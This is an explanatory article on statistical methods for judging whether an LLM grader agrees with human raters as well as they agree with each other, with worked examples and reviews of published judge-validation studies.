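The three quantities are much further apart for failures than for all outputs. A judge with 75% specific agreement on failures would score above the human–human figure, but below a fourth rater and 20 points below the ceiling. The estimates are rough because Rater 3 is stricter than the other two and 100 outputs is a small sample. They also assume that the raters make independent mistakes, which cannot be confirmed from the grades alone.

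### How accurate are raters when nobody knows the truth?

To claim that a judge is more accurate than people, we need an estimate of how accurate each is. Xu, Walder and Xu (2021), in *Humanly Certifying Superhuman Classifiers*, show how to put limits on both accuracies using only the raters' and the model's labels. They assume that every item has one correct label, even if nobody knows it. That assumption is doubtful for outputs with more than one defensible grade.

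Their limit on human accuracy assumes that when one rater is right, another is at least as likely to be right as usual. Two raters who are both right must agree, so their agreement is at least the product of their accuracies. For equally accurate raters, it follows that

average human accuracy ≤ √(average agreement between raters).

The raters with 82% agreement could thus be at most 90.6% accurate, and their true accuracy was 90%. This simple bound isn't guaranteed to hold if raters differ in accuracy, so Xu and colleagues also give a looser one that always holds under their assumption. It averages agreement over all pairs of raters, including each rater paired with themselves, which counts as perfect agreement.

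The limit on the model's accuracy works in the other direction:

model accuracy ≥ agreement between the model and the reference label.

This holds if, whenever the reference label is wrong, the model is at least as likely to choose the correct answer as any particular wrong one. The model and the label then sometimes agree on a wrong answer, but the model is right and the label wrong at least as often.

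If the model's minimum accuracy is above the raters' maximum, the model is more accurate than the average rater. Xu and colleagues applied this test to two collections of sentences with human labels. The Stanford Sentiment Treebank (SST) has labels for how positive or negative a sentence is, on a two-way or five-way scale. SNLI has labels for whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. The table also includes the limit given earlier for two raters with pass/fail grades, (1 + raw agreement) / 2. This limit also holds with more labels and for the average over several raters.

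| | SST, two labels | SST, five labels | SNLI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human accuracy at most: square root of agreement | 93.9% | 66.0% | 87.9% |
| Human accuracy at most: looser version | 96.0% | 79.0% | 90.4% |
| Human accuracy at most: (1 + agreement) / 2 | 94.1% | 71.8% | 88.6% |
| Best model's accuracy at least | 97.1% | 59.1% | 91.9% |

The (1 + agreement) / 2 limit is stricter than the other version on all three tasks, even though it assumes nothing about how the raters' mistakes are related.

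On SNLI, the best model exceeded all three limits, and Xu and colleagues calculated with over 99.9% confidence that it was more accurate than the average rater. On SST with two labels, the model also exceeded all three, but the test set is smaller and the confidence was at most 62%. With five labels, the method is inconclusive because the model's true accuracy could be anywhere above 59.1% and the raters' anywhere below the limits. The models date from 2021 or earlier, and "the average rater" refers to the people who labeled these sentences, not to experts.

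Xu and colleagues checked their assumptions on tasks with known answers. Ten crowd workers named the most common color in 100 images of colored shapes, then the most common shape in another 100 images. Both assumptions held. However, the models in this check had learned from computer-generated images instead of the workers' answers, so they could not pick up the workers' mistakes. A model trained on human labels can learn such mistakes, and if it repeats those in the reference labels, its agreement with the labels can be higher than its accuracy.

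### When raters share a bias

All the cases where a correct judge beats human–human agreement depend on raters making mostly different mistakes. In the earlier variation on Dataset A, both raters passed 25 outputs that cite nonexistent sources. A correct judge disagrees with both of them about the 25, and sides with one rater on each of the 20 outputs where they split. Compare it with a judge that also overlooks the fake sources but is otherwise always right:

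| Dataset A with 25 shared mistakes | Accuracy | Average agreement with a rater |
|---|---|---|
| Correct judge | 100% | 82.5% |
| Judge that overlooks fake sources | 87.5% | 95% |
| The other rater | 82.5% | 90% |

Human–human agreement of 90% is not an upper limit in this case either, because the judge that overlooks fake sources scores above it. The correct judge does score below it, as defenders of the upper limit could point out, but this shows only that agreement no longer tracks accuracy here. A developer who picked the judge with the higher agreement would pick the worse one.

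A few shared mistakes can cause this. With pass/fail grades, a correct judge falls below human–human agreement once the number of outputs both raters got wrong exceeds half the number they disagreed on. This threshold is lower when the raters agree more often. In Dataset A it is 10 outputs, or 5%, but if the raters had agreed on 98% of outputs, shared mistakes on just over 1% would be enough.

Adding raters doesn't help if they all miss the same errors. A majority of fifty people who don't check sources will still pass the 25 outputs. The label-noise ceiling then no longer applies to a judge that gives the correct grade. In Uto's derivation, the true score is the average grade the population of raters would give, so it includes any bias the whole population shares. A judge can reach the ceiling by predicting the average rater's opinion, including that bias.

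A bias can also be limited to one panel, for instance because the same person trained all its members. The formulas then count the shared errors as real differences between items, and give a ceiling that is too high. Suppose the variance of the shared errors is a quarter of that of the true scores. With a very large panel, the formula would put the ceiling at 1.00, but a judge that gave the true scores would reach only √(1/1.25) = 0.89. Uto warns that shared bias can lower the real ceiling in this way. The ceiling of 0.99 for the 80 speech raters likewise holds only if they shared no biases.

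*Averaging Bias* (2026) reports evidence of a shared bias in the human labels that researchers use to test judges. The task is to decide whether a text is faithful to its source, and under the strict rule a single unsupported sentence makes the whole text unfaithful. Across four benchmarks, people's labels for whole texts behaved more like an average over the sentences than like the strict rule. On two of the benchmarks, this held with all five of the language models used to judge the sentences, and on the other two it held with three of the five. A manual review confirmed that some texts with favorable human labels contained real errors. A judge that also averages over sentences will agree with these labels more than a judge that applies the rule correctly.

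Shared bias does not always ruin a comparison. *AltRA-Test* (2026) describes a simulation in which people and a judge tended to make the same error. The proposed test still accepted the better model every time and the worse one only 2% of the time. Whether a bias matters depends on how many outputs it affects and whether the judges being compared share it to different degrees.

A bias that the raters fully share can't be detected from their grades. Xu and colleagues recommend getting correct labels for a small set of items where possible. For Dataset A, that could mean drawing 30 outputs at random from the 150 that both raters passed and looking up every source they cite. On average, five of the 30 would cite a source that doesn't exist.

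## How should a judge be compared with human raters?

A fair comparison scores the judge and human raters on the same items, with the same coefficient and against the same kind of reference. If the judge's score is its agreement with a majority vote, the human score should be one person's agreement with a majority vote of other raters. Researchers often compare the judge's agreement with the majority to the agreement between individual raters, which gives the judge an easier test.

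Take three of the earlier raters who are each right 90% of the time, make independent mistakes and agree with each other on 82% of outputs. Their majority vote is right 97.2% of the time, so a fourth rater of the same quality would agree with it on 0.9 × 0.972 + 0.1 × 0.028 = 87.8% of outputs. A judge that agrees with the majority on 85% seems to beat the raters' 82%. But a judge needs to be right only 87% of the time to score 85%, so this one is less accurate than any of the raters:

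| Compared with | A rater who is right 90% of the time | A judge that is right 87% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| One other rater | 82% | 80% |
| The majority of three other raters | 87.8% | 85% |

The judge loses in both rows. It comes out ahead only if one compares its 85% with the raters' 82%.

The opposite mistake is to score each rater against a majority that includes the rater's own vote. The raters then score 91%. A judge that is right 93% of the time would score 90.6% against the same majority and seem slightly worse than the raters, although it makes fewer mistakes than any of them.

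Human agreement also depends on which items are graded. The two graders in Knight and colleagues' study agreed on 93% of a random sample of answers, but on 86% of a larger set that included doubtful cases. Neither figure would be a fair standard for a judge tested on the other set.

Researchers use at least four procedures to make the comparison. To show how they work, here is an invented judge that graded the 100 outputs in Dataset B:

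| Who failed the output | Outputs | Outputs the judge failed |
|---|---|---|
| All three raters | 12 | 9 |
| Raters 1 and 3 | 4 | 2 |
| Raters 2 and 3 | 4 | 2 |
| Rater 3 only | 8 | 1 |
| Rater 1 only | 1 | 0 |
| Rater 2 only | 1 | 0 |
| Nobody | 70 | 2 |

This judge matches the majority vote on 90 outputs. That is above the 88% agreement between raters, but below the 92% estimated earlier for a fourth rater.

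### Average agreement

The simplest fair procedure compares individuals with individuals:

1. Compute the judge's agreement with each rater separately, and average the results.
2. Compute the agreement of each pair of raters, and average those.
3. Compare the two averages.

In Dataset B, the judge agrees with Raters 1 and 2 on 89% of outputs each and with Rater 3 on 84%, an average of 87.3%. This is slightly below the raters' average agreement with each other, which is 88%.

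*GDPval* (2025), a benchmark of professional work tasks, popularized a version of this metric. Singh, Yogin and colleagues (2026), in *MKA*, write it as a formula for pass/fail verdicts. Let a pass be 1 and a fail be 0. For each criterion, let *H* be one person's verdict and *R* the verdict from one run of the judge. Then

judge–human agreement = average of 1 − |*H* − *R*| over all pairs of a person and a run,

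human–human agreement = average of 1 − |*H* − *H′*| over all pairs of different people.

If two experts pass a criterion, a third fails it, and the judge passes it in all three runs, judge–human agreement is 6/9 and human–human agreement is 1/3. The benchmark averages these rates over all criteria.

In *GDPval*, experts in the relevant occupation ranked unlabeled pieces of work, and each comparison took them more than an hour. The automatic grader agreed with the experts 66% of the time, and the experts agreed with each other 71% of the time. The 5-point gap is larger than it looks, because random guessing would match an expert's choice in about half of two-way comparisons. If ties are rare, the grader is 16 points above chance and the experts are 21.

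With two raters and pass/fail grades, the difference between the averages depends on only two counts. Where the raters split, any judge must side with exactly one of them, so its average agreement on that item is 50% while theirs is zero. Where they agree, the judge can only equal them or contradict both. Hence

judge–human minus human–human agreement = (half the split items − items on which the judge contradicts both raters) / all items.

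A judge reaches parity with human raters more easily when the raters disagree more with each other. If two raters agree on only 60 of 100 outputs, a judge can contradict them on 20 of those 60 and still average 60% agreement with the two raters. A vague rubric therefore lowers the standard for the judge, and a claim of "human-level agreement" means little unless the human agreement rate is reported with it.

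### Leaving one rater out

Leaving one rater out is the natural procedure when the reference is a combined label:

1. Set one rater aside and combine the grades of the others into a label.
2. Score the absent rater against this label.
3. Score the judge against the same label.
4. Repeat for every rater, and compare the averages.

Step 3 is easy to get wrong. If the judge is scored against the full panel's label while each person is scored against a smaller panel's, the judge's reference label is more accurate. With the 90% raters, an equally accurate grader from outside the panel would score 89.3% against a majority of five but 87.8% against a majority of three.

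A majority vote also needs an odd number of remaining raters. Leaving one out of three leaves two, who have no majority when they split. One solution is to average the agreement with each remaining rater. In Dataset B, that gives these results:

| Rater set aside | That rater's agreement with the other two | Judge's agreement with the same two |
|---|---|---|
| Rater 1 | 88.5% | 86.5% |
| Rater 2 | 88.5% | 86.5% |
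| Rater 3 | 87.0% | 89.0% |

The overall averages are the same as in the first procedure, 88% and 87.3%, but this version also shows which raters the judge could replace. Here the judge does better than Rater 3, the strictest of the three, and worse than the other two.

### Replacing one rater with the judge

Another procedure keeps the panel the same size. Researchers compute agreement for the human panel, then recompute it with the judge replacing each rater in turn. In Dataset B, raw agreement falls from 88% to 86.7% when the judge replaces Rater 1 or Rater 2, and rises to 89.3% when it replaces Rater 3.

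The result looks close to the human one partly because most of the panel is still human. In a panel of *m* raters, the judge is in only 2/*m* of the pairs. The average for Dataset B after replacement is 87.6%, so the judge's shortfall shrinks from 0.7 to 0.4 points. In a panel of ten, even a useless judge would leave four-fifths of the pairs unaffected.

Yang, Ma and colleagues (2026) used this procedure in *DeepSurvey* to validate the judge for their system, which writes literature surveys. Experts compared two surveys on the same topic and chose the better one or called a tie. Fleiss' kappa was 0.658 for the human panel and 0.640 after a language model replaced one expert. When the replacement answered at random, kappa was still 0.246, which shows how much agreement the remaining experts supply by themselves.

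The pairwise figures do not have this problem. Cohen's kappa averaged 0.646 between the model and an expert, and 0.696 between two experts. This gap of 0.05 is nearly three times the 0.018 gap between the panels. The human study covered six topics with four experts each, so neither gap is precise.

### The alternative annotator test

The procedures so far produce two numbers but no rule for deciding whether the judge is good enough. *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge* (Calderon, Reichart and Dror, 2025) proposes one. It requires at least three human raters, and the paper suggests having them rate 50 to 100 randomly chosen items.

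1. Set one rater aside. For each item, find the share of the remaining raters who gave the same grade as the judge, and the share who gave the same grade as the absent rater. (For numeric scores, use the distance from the remaining raters' scores.)
2. Find the proportion of items on which the judge's share is at least as high as the absent rater's. This is the judge's advantage probability. Compute the rater's in the same way. Ties count for both.
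3. Choose a tolerance, ε, for how much worse the judge may be. The null hypothesis is that the judge's probability is no higher than the rater's minus ε. The alternative is that it is higher.
4. Test this with a paired *t*-test. If *d* is the rater's probability minus the judge's, *s* the standard deviation of the item-level differences and *n* the number of items, then *t* = (*d* − ε) / (*s*/√*n*). A sufficiently negative *t* rejects the null hypothesis.
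5. Repeat for every rater, with a correction for running several related tests.
6. The winning rate is the share of raters for whom the test rejected the null hypothesis. If it is at least one half, the judge passes.

When Rater 1 is set aside in Dataset B and compared with the judge, Rater 1 is closer to the other two raters on five outputs, the judge is closer on three, and they tie on 92. The advantage probabilities are 0.97 for Rater 1 and 0.95 for the judge, so *d* = 0.02. With ε = 0.1, *t* is (0.02 − 0.1) / (0.284/10) = −2.8 and the p-value is about 0.003, so the judge wins against Rater 1. It also wins against the other two raters, which makes its winning rate 1. With ε = 0.05, it wins against none of the three raters.

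A win therefore means that the judge is not worse than the rater by more than the tolerance. Statisticians call this a non-inferiority test, and its result depends heavily on the tolerance. Calderon and colleagues recommend 0.2 when the raters are experts, 0.15 for skilled raters and 0.1 for crowd workers, because replacing an expert saves more money and effort. They based these values partly on trials with four models, which all passed on nearly every dataset when the tolerance was above 0.3 and failed on nearly every one when it was below 0.05.

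Whether experts justify a larger tolerance is debatable. Their expense is a reason for a larger one, but developers also tend to hire them for tasks where mistakes have serious consequences, such as medical answers, which is a reason for a smaller one. Calderon and colleagues do list the consequences of mistakes among the things a researcher should consider, and they accept any tolerance the researcher can justify.

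A large tolerance is especially risky when failures are rare. Consider a judge that passes every output in Dataset B without reading it. With Rater 1 set aside, Rater 1 does better on the 12 unanimous failures, the judge does better on one output, and they tie on the other 87. So *d* is only 0.11. The same is true for Rater 2, and for Rater 3 it is 0.04. At the tolerance recommended for experts, this judge beats all three raters and passes the test with a winning rate of 1:

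| Dataset B | Raters | Invented judge | Judge that passes everything |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average agreement with a rater | 88% | 87.3% | 79.3% |
| Raters beaten, tolerance 0.2 | – | 3 of 3 | 3 of 3 |
| Raters beaten, tolerance 0.1 | – | 3 of 3 | 0 of 3 |

Something similar happened in Calderon and colleagues' own results on the summaries in SummEval. A small model, Mistral 7B, had the highest average advantage probability of six models, even though its scores had a correlation of only 0.12 with the experts'. The experts gave the top score for consistency 89% of the time, and Mistral was the only model that gave it about as often. Calderon and colleagues regard this as a strength of their measure, since correlation did not reflect how closely Mistral's scores matched the experts'. It is a weakness for a developer who wants to find the inconsistent summaries. Calderon and colleagues suggest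 correcting for unbalanced grades by giving more weight to items with rarer grades, which seems essential for tests of failure detection.

### Published comparisons

The idea that language models grade about as well as people owes much to the 2023 paper that introduced MT-Bench. Later papers still cite its finding that GPT-4 agreed with human evaluators more than 80% of the time. Calderon and colleagues applied their test to 120 MT-Bench comparisons graded by experts. GPT-4o matched the experts' majority vote on 68% of them, while individual experts agreed with each other 66% of the time. Comparing those two figures is a mistake that makes GPT-4o look better than an expert. In the test, it beat none of the three experts, even with a tolerance of 0.2.

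Two studies directly claim that their judges match human raters. *SLR-Eval* (2026) tests whether AI agents can find the flaws in software design proposals. Its judges decide whether an agent's answer satisfies each criterion in a rubric. In *RouterWorld*, Li, Emelin and colleagues (2026) used Claude Sonnet 4.5 to mark models' answers as correct or incorrect, and concluded that it works at "human-level reliability".

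| Study | Human grades | What the study compared | Judge | People | Does it support "human level"? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MT-Bench data in Calderon and colleagues | 120 comparisons, 3 experts | Judge with majority; rater with rater | 68% | 66% | No, the references differ |
| *GDPval* | Public set of 220 tasks | Average agreement | 66% | 71% | No |
| Singh and colleagues, MKA | 50 pieces of work, 3 experts each | Average agreement | 96.2% | 99.8% | No |
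| *SLR-Eval* | 852 criteria, 2 reviewers | Average Cohen's kappa | 0.74 | 0.75 | Yes, on average |
| *EUDAIMONIA*, first study | 90 replies, 2 raters each | Pooled Cohen's kappa | 0.71 | 0.76 | Unclear, small sample |
| *EUDAIMONIA*, second study | 180 replies, 2 raters each | Pooled Cohen's kappa | 0.65 | 0.73 | Unclear, probably slightly below |
| Yang and colleagues, DeepSurvey | 6 topics, 4 experts each | Fleiss' kappa after replacing one expert | 0.640 | 0.658 | Unclear, very small sample |
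| Li, Emelin and colleagues, RouterWorld | 150 answers, 6 experts | Judge with consensus (Cohen's); all raters (Fleiss') | 0.835 | 0.835 | No, the references differ |

The exact match in the last row is a coincidence between two different quantities. Li, Emelin and colleagues also publish the figures needed for a fair comparison. Averaged over the six experts, the judge agreed with an individual expert on 92.5% of answers (kappa 0.84). Two experts agreed with each other on 95% (kappa 0.89). The judge thus disagreed with an expert about one and a half times as often as another expert did, though that may well be good enough for the study's purpose.

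The experts could also skip answers they could not grade confidently, and the comparisons with individual experts cover only 86 to 100 of the 150 answers. Skipping probably raised agreement among the experts. It also makes Fleiss' kappa hard to interpret, because the formula assumes every item has the same number of grades.

In MKA, a benchmark of office tasks that involve charts, plans and other images, the judge has the highest agreement in the table but is still clearly below human level. Singh and colleagues describe its 96.2% as 96.4% of human–human agreement. That ratio makes the judge look closer to human level than it is, because even a judge that passed every criterion would reach about two-thirds of the human figure. Disagreement rates show the gap more clearly. The judge disagreed with an expert on 3.8% of verdicts, roughly twenty times the 0.2% on which two experts disagreed.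 The experts agreed so closely because the rubric requires specific values and formats. The judge was at a disadvantage because, unlike the experts, it could not see the task's input files.

*SLR-Eval* has the best evidence that a judge can agree with human raters as often as they agree with each other. Two reviewers independently graded 28 agents' answers on all their criteria, 852 in total. The reviewers agreed with each other on 89.6% of criteria, and a single verdict from a judge agreed with one of them on 89.9% on average. The benchmark uses the combined verdict of three models that each grade three times. This panel agreed with one reviewer on 92.4% of criteria and with the other on 89.7%, so it agreed with each reviewer at least as often as they agreed with each other. The study had only two reviewers, so it cannot show whether they were typical.

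*EUDAIMONIA*, which checks chatbots' replies for flattery, false intimacy and similar faults, reports percentages from which the counts can be recovered. In the first study, the two raters disagreed on 10 of the 90 replies, and the judge contradicted both raters on 7. The formula above gives (5 − 7) / 90, so the judge's average agreement with the raters was 2.2 percentage points lower than their agreement with each other. In the second study, the raters disagreed on 24 of 180 replies and the judge contradicted both on 20, which puts the judge 4.4 points lower. If the two studies are combined and the replies are independent, the judge is 3.7 points lower, with a 95% interval from 8 points below the human figure to slightly above it. The data are therefore compatible with the judge matching the human figure or falling substantially below it.

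A small study will often miss a real difference between a judge and human raters, so two close kappas don't prove equivalence, though many papers treat them as proof. To claim equivalence, researchers should decide in advance how large a shortfall they would accept, then show that the whole confidence interval for the difference lies within that limit. They should compute the interval from the paired difference on each item, because the judge and the raters graded the same outputs and tend to do badly on the same ones.

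### What a matching average can hide

Average agreement between the invented judge for Dataset B and the raters is less than one percentage point below the average agreement between raters. The gap is wider on failures, where specific agreement is 71% between raters but 65% between the judge and a rater, because the judge passed 7 of the 20 outputs that the majority failed. Easy agreement on the 70 outputs that nobody failed offsets most of this difference in the overall average.

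An average over several criteria can hide poor agreement on one of them in the same way. The second study for EUDAIMONIA had 20 replies for each of nine rules. The main judge, Claude Opus 4.6, agreed with people more often than people agreed with each other on three of the rules, including the one against expressing emotions (92.5% compared with 85%). On flattery, people agreed with each other on 90% of replies, but the judge agreed with them on only 70%, and two other models on 65%. Twenty replies are too few to measure the gap well, and the three models were tested on the same twenty. Still, a developer worried mainly about flattery should not rely on the pooled kappa of 0.65.

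The direction of the errors also matters. In SLR-Eval, the two reviewers found 236 and 275 of the 852 criteria satisfied, and the panel of judges found 191. The panel disagreed with the second reviewer on 88 criteria, 86 of which only the reviewer marked as satisfied. Kappa barely reflects this imbalance. It was 0.74 and would still have been 0.74 if the 88 disagreements had been split evenly between the two directions.

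Random errors tend to cancel when a benchmark averages over many items, but errors in one direction do not. The panel credited agents with about a quarter fewer criteria than the reviewers did on average, so the agents' scores are too low by the reviewers' standards. The rankings can still be correct if the judge is equally strict with every agent. The panel ranked the two agents on each task in the same order as one reviewer did on 12 of 14 tasks, and as the other did on 11.

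The RouterWorld judge was strict too. Its published precision and recall imply that it rejected 10 of the 92 answers that the experts' consensus accepted, and accepted 2 of the 58 that the consensus rejected. In MKA, the judge passed 7.1% of the criteria that most experts failed, often by giving credit for a value that was not the model's final answer. It failed 2.1% of the criteria that most experts passed, often because it required exact wording. Since passes were about twice as common as fails, the two kinds of error nearly cancelled, and the judge's overall failure rate was only about one percentage point below the experts'. A judge can therefore match the experts' failure rate without failing the right items. Researchers should report both error rates, along with the failure rates of the judge and of each rater.

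### Scoring only the items on which people agreed

Some studies drop the items that the raters disputed and score the judge on the rest. In SLR-Eval, the panel matched the reviewers on 95.8% of the 763 criteria the reviewers agreed on. This figure can't be meaningfully compared with human agreement, which is 100% on those criteria by construction. The right comparison uses all 852 criteria, where the panel's average agreement with the reviewers was 91.0% and the reviewers' agreement with each other was 89.6%.

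The panel contradicted both reviewers on 32 criteria, and the reviewers disagreed with each other on 89. A judge matches the human average if its contradictions don't exceed half the reviewers' disagreements. The limit here is 44, so the panel meets it. In all 32 cases the panel withheld credit that both reviewers gave, which is 15% of the 211 criteria they agreed were satisfied. It made no errors on the 552 they agreed were not satisfied.

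Restricting a test to items raters agree on does not remove all the noise from the labels. Beata Beigman Klebanov and Eyal Beigman argue in *From Annotator Agreement to Noise Models* (2009) that if raters guess on hard items, some guesses will match by chance, and those items will stay in the agreed set with unreliable labels.

Dataset A can illustrate this. Suppose its 20 split outputs came from 40 hard ones, half of them true failures, on which both raters tossed a coin. They would agree by chance on the other 20, both failing about 10 and both passing about 10, and half of those labels would be wrong:

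| Dataset A, agreed outputs | Number | From matching guesses | Wrong labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both raters failed | 30 | 10 | 5 (17%) |
| Both raters passed | 150 | 10 | 5 (3%) |
| Total | 180 | 20 | 10 (6%) |

A judge that graded every output correctly would score 94.4% on the agreed set. The label errors are concentrated in the failures, where one agreed label in six is wrong. On the 20 hard outputs in the agreed set, a perfect judge would score no better than chance, so the test could not identify a judge that was good at hard cases. Adding a third rater and requiring unanimity would halve the number of matching guesses, but would also remove more of the hard outputs from the test.

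A report can reasonably also include the judge's score on only the items where raters agreed, since a judge that contradicts two people who agree has probably made a mistake. The share of items removed should appear next to that score, because a developer will use the judge on all outputs, including those that people would disagree about.

### Why a failure-heavy test set needs its own human figure

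Because failures are often rare, developers build test sets that contain more of them. They may then compare the judge's score on the new set with a human score from an ordinary sample. This breaks the requirement to score both on the same items and can greatly distort the comparison.

The raters in the earlier example catch 80% of failures and recognize 95% of good outputs. Suppose that a judge catches only 65% of failures but recognizes 99% of good outputs, and that all mistakes are independent.

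| Failures in the set | Comparison | Raw agreement | Cohen's kappa | Specific agreement on failures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | Two raters | 86% | 0.56 | 65% |
| 20% | Judge and rater | 87% | 0.54 | 62% |
| 60% | Two raters | 77% | 0.54 | 77% |
| 60% | Judge and rater | 73% | 0.46 | 70% |

On the ordinary sample, the judge has higher raw agreement than a second rater, even though it misses 35% of the failures and the raters miss 20%. On the failure-heavy set, the judge's agreement is 73%, four points below the second rater's. Comparing that 73% with the raters' 86% on the ordinary sample would make the gap look like 13 points. Nine of those points come from the change of items, and a judge exactly as good as the raters would lose them too.

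A judge's results on a set with many failures also do not transfer to a set with few. Singh and colleagues removed some redundant passing criteria to keep a balanced mix, and the experts marked 34% of the remaining criteria as failed. If the judge had the same error rates on passing and failing criteria in a set where the experts marked only 5% as failed, its agreement with them would rise from 96.2% to 97.7%, but about 30% of its fail verdicts would be wrong, compared with about 4% in the study.

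The human agreement figure should therefore come from at least two people who grade the failure-heavy set, or a random part of it, without seeing the judge's verdicts. The set also needs some good outputs, so that false alarms can show up. As with any failure subset, developers should not use the grades being compared to choose the outputs, for example by sending people only those the judge failed.

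## What if more than one grade is defensible?

Most of the calculations so far assume that every output has one correct grade, so when two raters disagree, at least one of them is wrong. This assumption holds for an answer that cites a nonexistent source, but not for a reply that one rater finds warm and another finds patronizing. If both grades are defensible, a majority vote only shows which view was more common on that panel and doesn't correct an error.

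*The "Problem" of Human Label Variation* (Plank, 2022) uses the term "human label variation" for plausible differences between people's labels, and "error" for differences with causes such as inattention. Plank avoids the word "disagreement" because it implies that the two views can't both hold. Far more people would argue about whether a comment is toxic than about whether a photo contains a bird. Plank cites a 2019 study by Pavlick and Kwiatkowski that found plausible variation in at least 20% of its data.

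Graders of model outputs may disagree because the rubric is vague, context is missing or their values differ. The rubric in Knight and colleagues' study had no rule for answers that contained the reference answer by chance. Graders lack context when they don't know who asked a medical question and the answer is safe for most adults but dangerous for someone with kidney disease. The two instructors who saw the same flaw in a research proposal scored it differently because their values differed. A clearer rule fixes a vague rubric, and more information fixes missing context. A rule can also make raters with different values give the same grade, but only by favoring some values over others.

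Plank lists separating error from real variation as an open problem. Researchers can ask raters for written reasons. They can also have raters grade some outputs twice, since those who guessed are more likely to change their grade.

### When someone has to decide

A benchmark has to support a decision, such as whether to release a model or whether a content filter should block a reply. Researchers can keep every grade and still reach a decision by setting a threshold, for example by failing an output if at least 30% of raters fail it. A low threshold makes sense for dangerous advice and a higher one for clumsy style. Researchers should state the threshold because it changes how many failures a model has, as it did in Dataset B.

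Adjudication helps when a fact or an existing rule can settle the dispute. If one rater shows that a cited source doesn't exist, the other will usually concede, and the final label will be better than one chosen by vote. When the rubric doesn't settle the dispute, adjudication hides that gap. The adjudicator has to invent a rule, and if nobody writes it down, the next panel will split on the same kind of output. The published labels will still look unanimous, and a judge will lose points for giving a grade that half the raters gave.

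Researchers can avoid this by adding each new rule to the rubric and publishing the original grades next to the final ones. Plank urges dataset creators to release individual labels, even if only for a small part of the data, along with information about the raters and how they worked. Plank also objects to dropping disputed items, because it wastes data and can lead to worse models when researchers train on the remaining items.

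### What "ceiling" means when raters split

Suppose half of all competent raters would fail an output and the other half would pass it. We pick one rater at random and ask a judge to match that person's grade. The judge will be right half the time whatever it answers, because studying the output can't reveal which rater we picked. In general, if a share *p* of raters would fail the output, no judge can match a randomly chosen rater's grade more often than the larger of *p* and 1 − *p*.

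Now take 100 outputs. Competent raters would all pass 60 of them, all fail 20, and split evenly on the other 20. Any judge that gets the 80 clear outputs right will match a randomly chosen rater on 90 outputs on average, however it grades the rest. Judges that reach this limit can still differ in other ways:

| Grades on the 20 disputed outputs | Raw agreement with a rater | Failure rate | Specific agreement on failures |
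|---|---|---|---|
| Judge passes them all | 90% | 20% | 80% |
| Judge fails them all | 90% | 40% | 86% |
| Judge tosses a coin | 90% | 30% | 83% |
| A second rater | 90% | 30% | 83% |

All three judges have the same raw agreement, but one reports twice as many failures as another. Specific agreement on failures is highest for the strictest judge, even though raters are evenly split on the disputed outputs. So researchers should compare failure rates as well as agreement when many outputs have no settled grade.

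Scoring the judge against a majority vote of three or five raters does not raise the 90% limit, because chance still decides the majority on the disputed outputs. Adding independent raters moves the label-noise ceiling toward 100% only when each output has one true grade.

A judge can do much better if it reports the share of raters who would fail the output. One way to score it is to square the difference between the reported share *q* and the share of a panel who actually failed the output. With *k* randomly chosen raters, the average result is

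expected squared error = (*q* − *p*)² + *p*(1 − *p*)/*k*.

The first term is the judge's own error. The second comes from the luck of who was on the panel, and it shrinks as the panel grows. For the output that divides raters evenly:

| Raters on the panel | Judge reports 50% | Judge reports 100% (a plain "fail") |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.250 | 0.500 |
| 3 | 0.083 | 0.333 |
| 10 | 0.025 | 0.275 |
| 100 | 0.003 | 0.253 |

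With a large panel, the judge that reports how the raters split gets a nearly perfect score even on an output where no single grade could match more than half of them. The ceiling therefore depends on the scoring method as well as on the outputs and the raters. If the judge must give one grade, the ceiling is the average share of raters who give each output its most common grade, and a human grader faces the same limit. If the judge may report a share for each grade, the ceiling depends mainly on the number of raters.

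Small panels make the single-grade ceiling look too high. When three people grade an output that divides raters evenly, all three agree a quarter of the time, and the majority contains 75% of the panel on average. With ten people the figure is 62%, still well above the true 50%.

### Forced choices and response sets

A single rater, whether a person or a model, may also consider more than one grade correct when the criteria have several valid interpretations. Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues (2025) call this "rating indeterminacy" in *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy*.

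Most studies use forced choice, where the rater must pick one grade. The alternative is a response set, which contains every grade the rater considers reasonable. For a pass/fail question the set can be "pass", "fail" or both. An earlier version of the paper, *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems in the Absence of Gold Labels* (2025), explains that forced choice loses information whenever there are more possible response sets than grades. These three groups of raters would give identical forced-choice grades:

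| What the raters think | Forced choice: fail | Accept "fail" | Accept "pass" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Half accept only "fail", half only "pass" | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| All accept both and pick at random | 50% | 100% | 100% |
| Half accept only "fail"; half accept both and pick "pass" | 50% | 100% | 50% |

The choice of method can change which judge looks best. Suppose that on the 20 disputed outputs people accept both grades, but pick "fail" when they have to choose. Judge X also accepts both but picks "pass", while Judge Y accepts only "fail". Under forced choice, Judge Y matches people on all 20 and Judge X on none. Comparing response sets reverses this result, because Judge X accepts the same two grades as people and Judge Y accepts only one.

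To see how much this matters, Guerdan and colleagues tested how well commercial language models could replace people in two jobs, using 11 rating tasks on properties such as relevance, fluency, factual consistency and toxicity. The first job was filtering, where the model should block the same outputs as people would at a given threshold. The second was estimating the share of outputs with some property, such as toxicity. For each common measure of agreement, they chose the model with the best score and checked how much worse it did these jobs than the best available model.

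The existing human data contained only forced choices, so they had to simulate people's response sets. They varied the chance that a rater who picked the negative option, such as "not fluent", would also have accepted the positive one. They took the range of values from the models, which they had asked for both forced choices and response sets, ten times per item. For the fluency of SummEval's summaries, this chance varied widely across models, from 0.10 to 0.53.

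In the final version, with nine models, judges selected by forced-choice validation performed as much as 31% worse than those selected with response sets. On SummEval fluency, one forced-choice measure ranked GPT-3.5 Turbo above Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and choosing GPT-3.5 Turbo added 28 percentage points to the error in the estimated share of fluent summaries. On SNLI, however, the model with the highest Cohen's kappa was also the best at estimating shares.

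The 31% is a worst case that depends on the simulated response sets. The experiments show that forced choice can lead to a bad selection if people resolve doubt differently from models. It is still unknown how people would really fill in response sets for these items, and the simulation assumes that all raters on a task turn their sets into choices in the same way.

Guerdan and colleagues make four recommendations, depending on what data a researcher can get:

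1. Write the task so that every rater knows what to do when in doubt, for instance by adding a "maybe" option and defining when to use it.
2. If that isn't possible, collect response sets. For each grade, compare the share of people who accept it with how often the judge accepts it, and average the squared differences.
3. If forced choices already exist, collect both kinds of grade for a small subset and use them to estimate the missing response sets. In the experiments, 100 paired ratings worked almost as well as complete information.
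4. If only forced choices are available, use a distributional measure, which compares the full spread of grades and not just the most common one.

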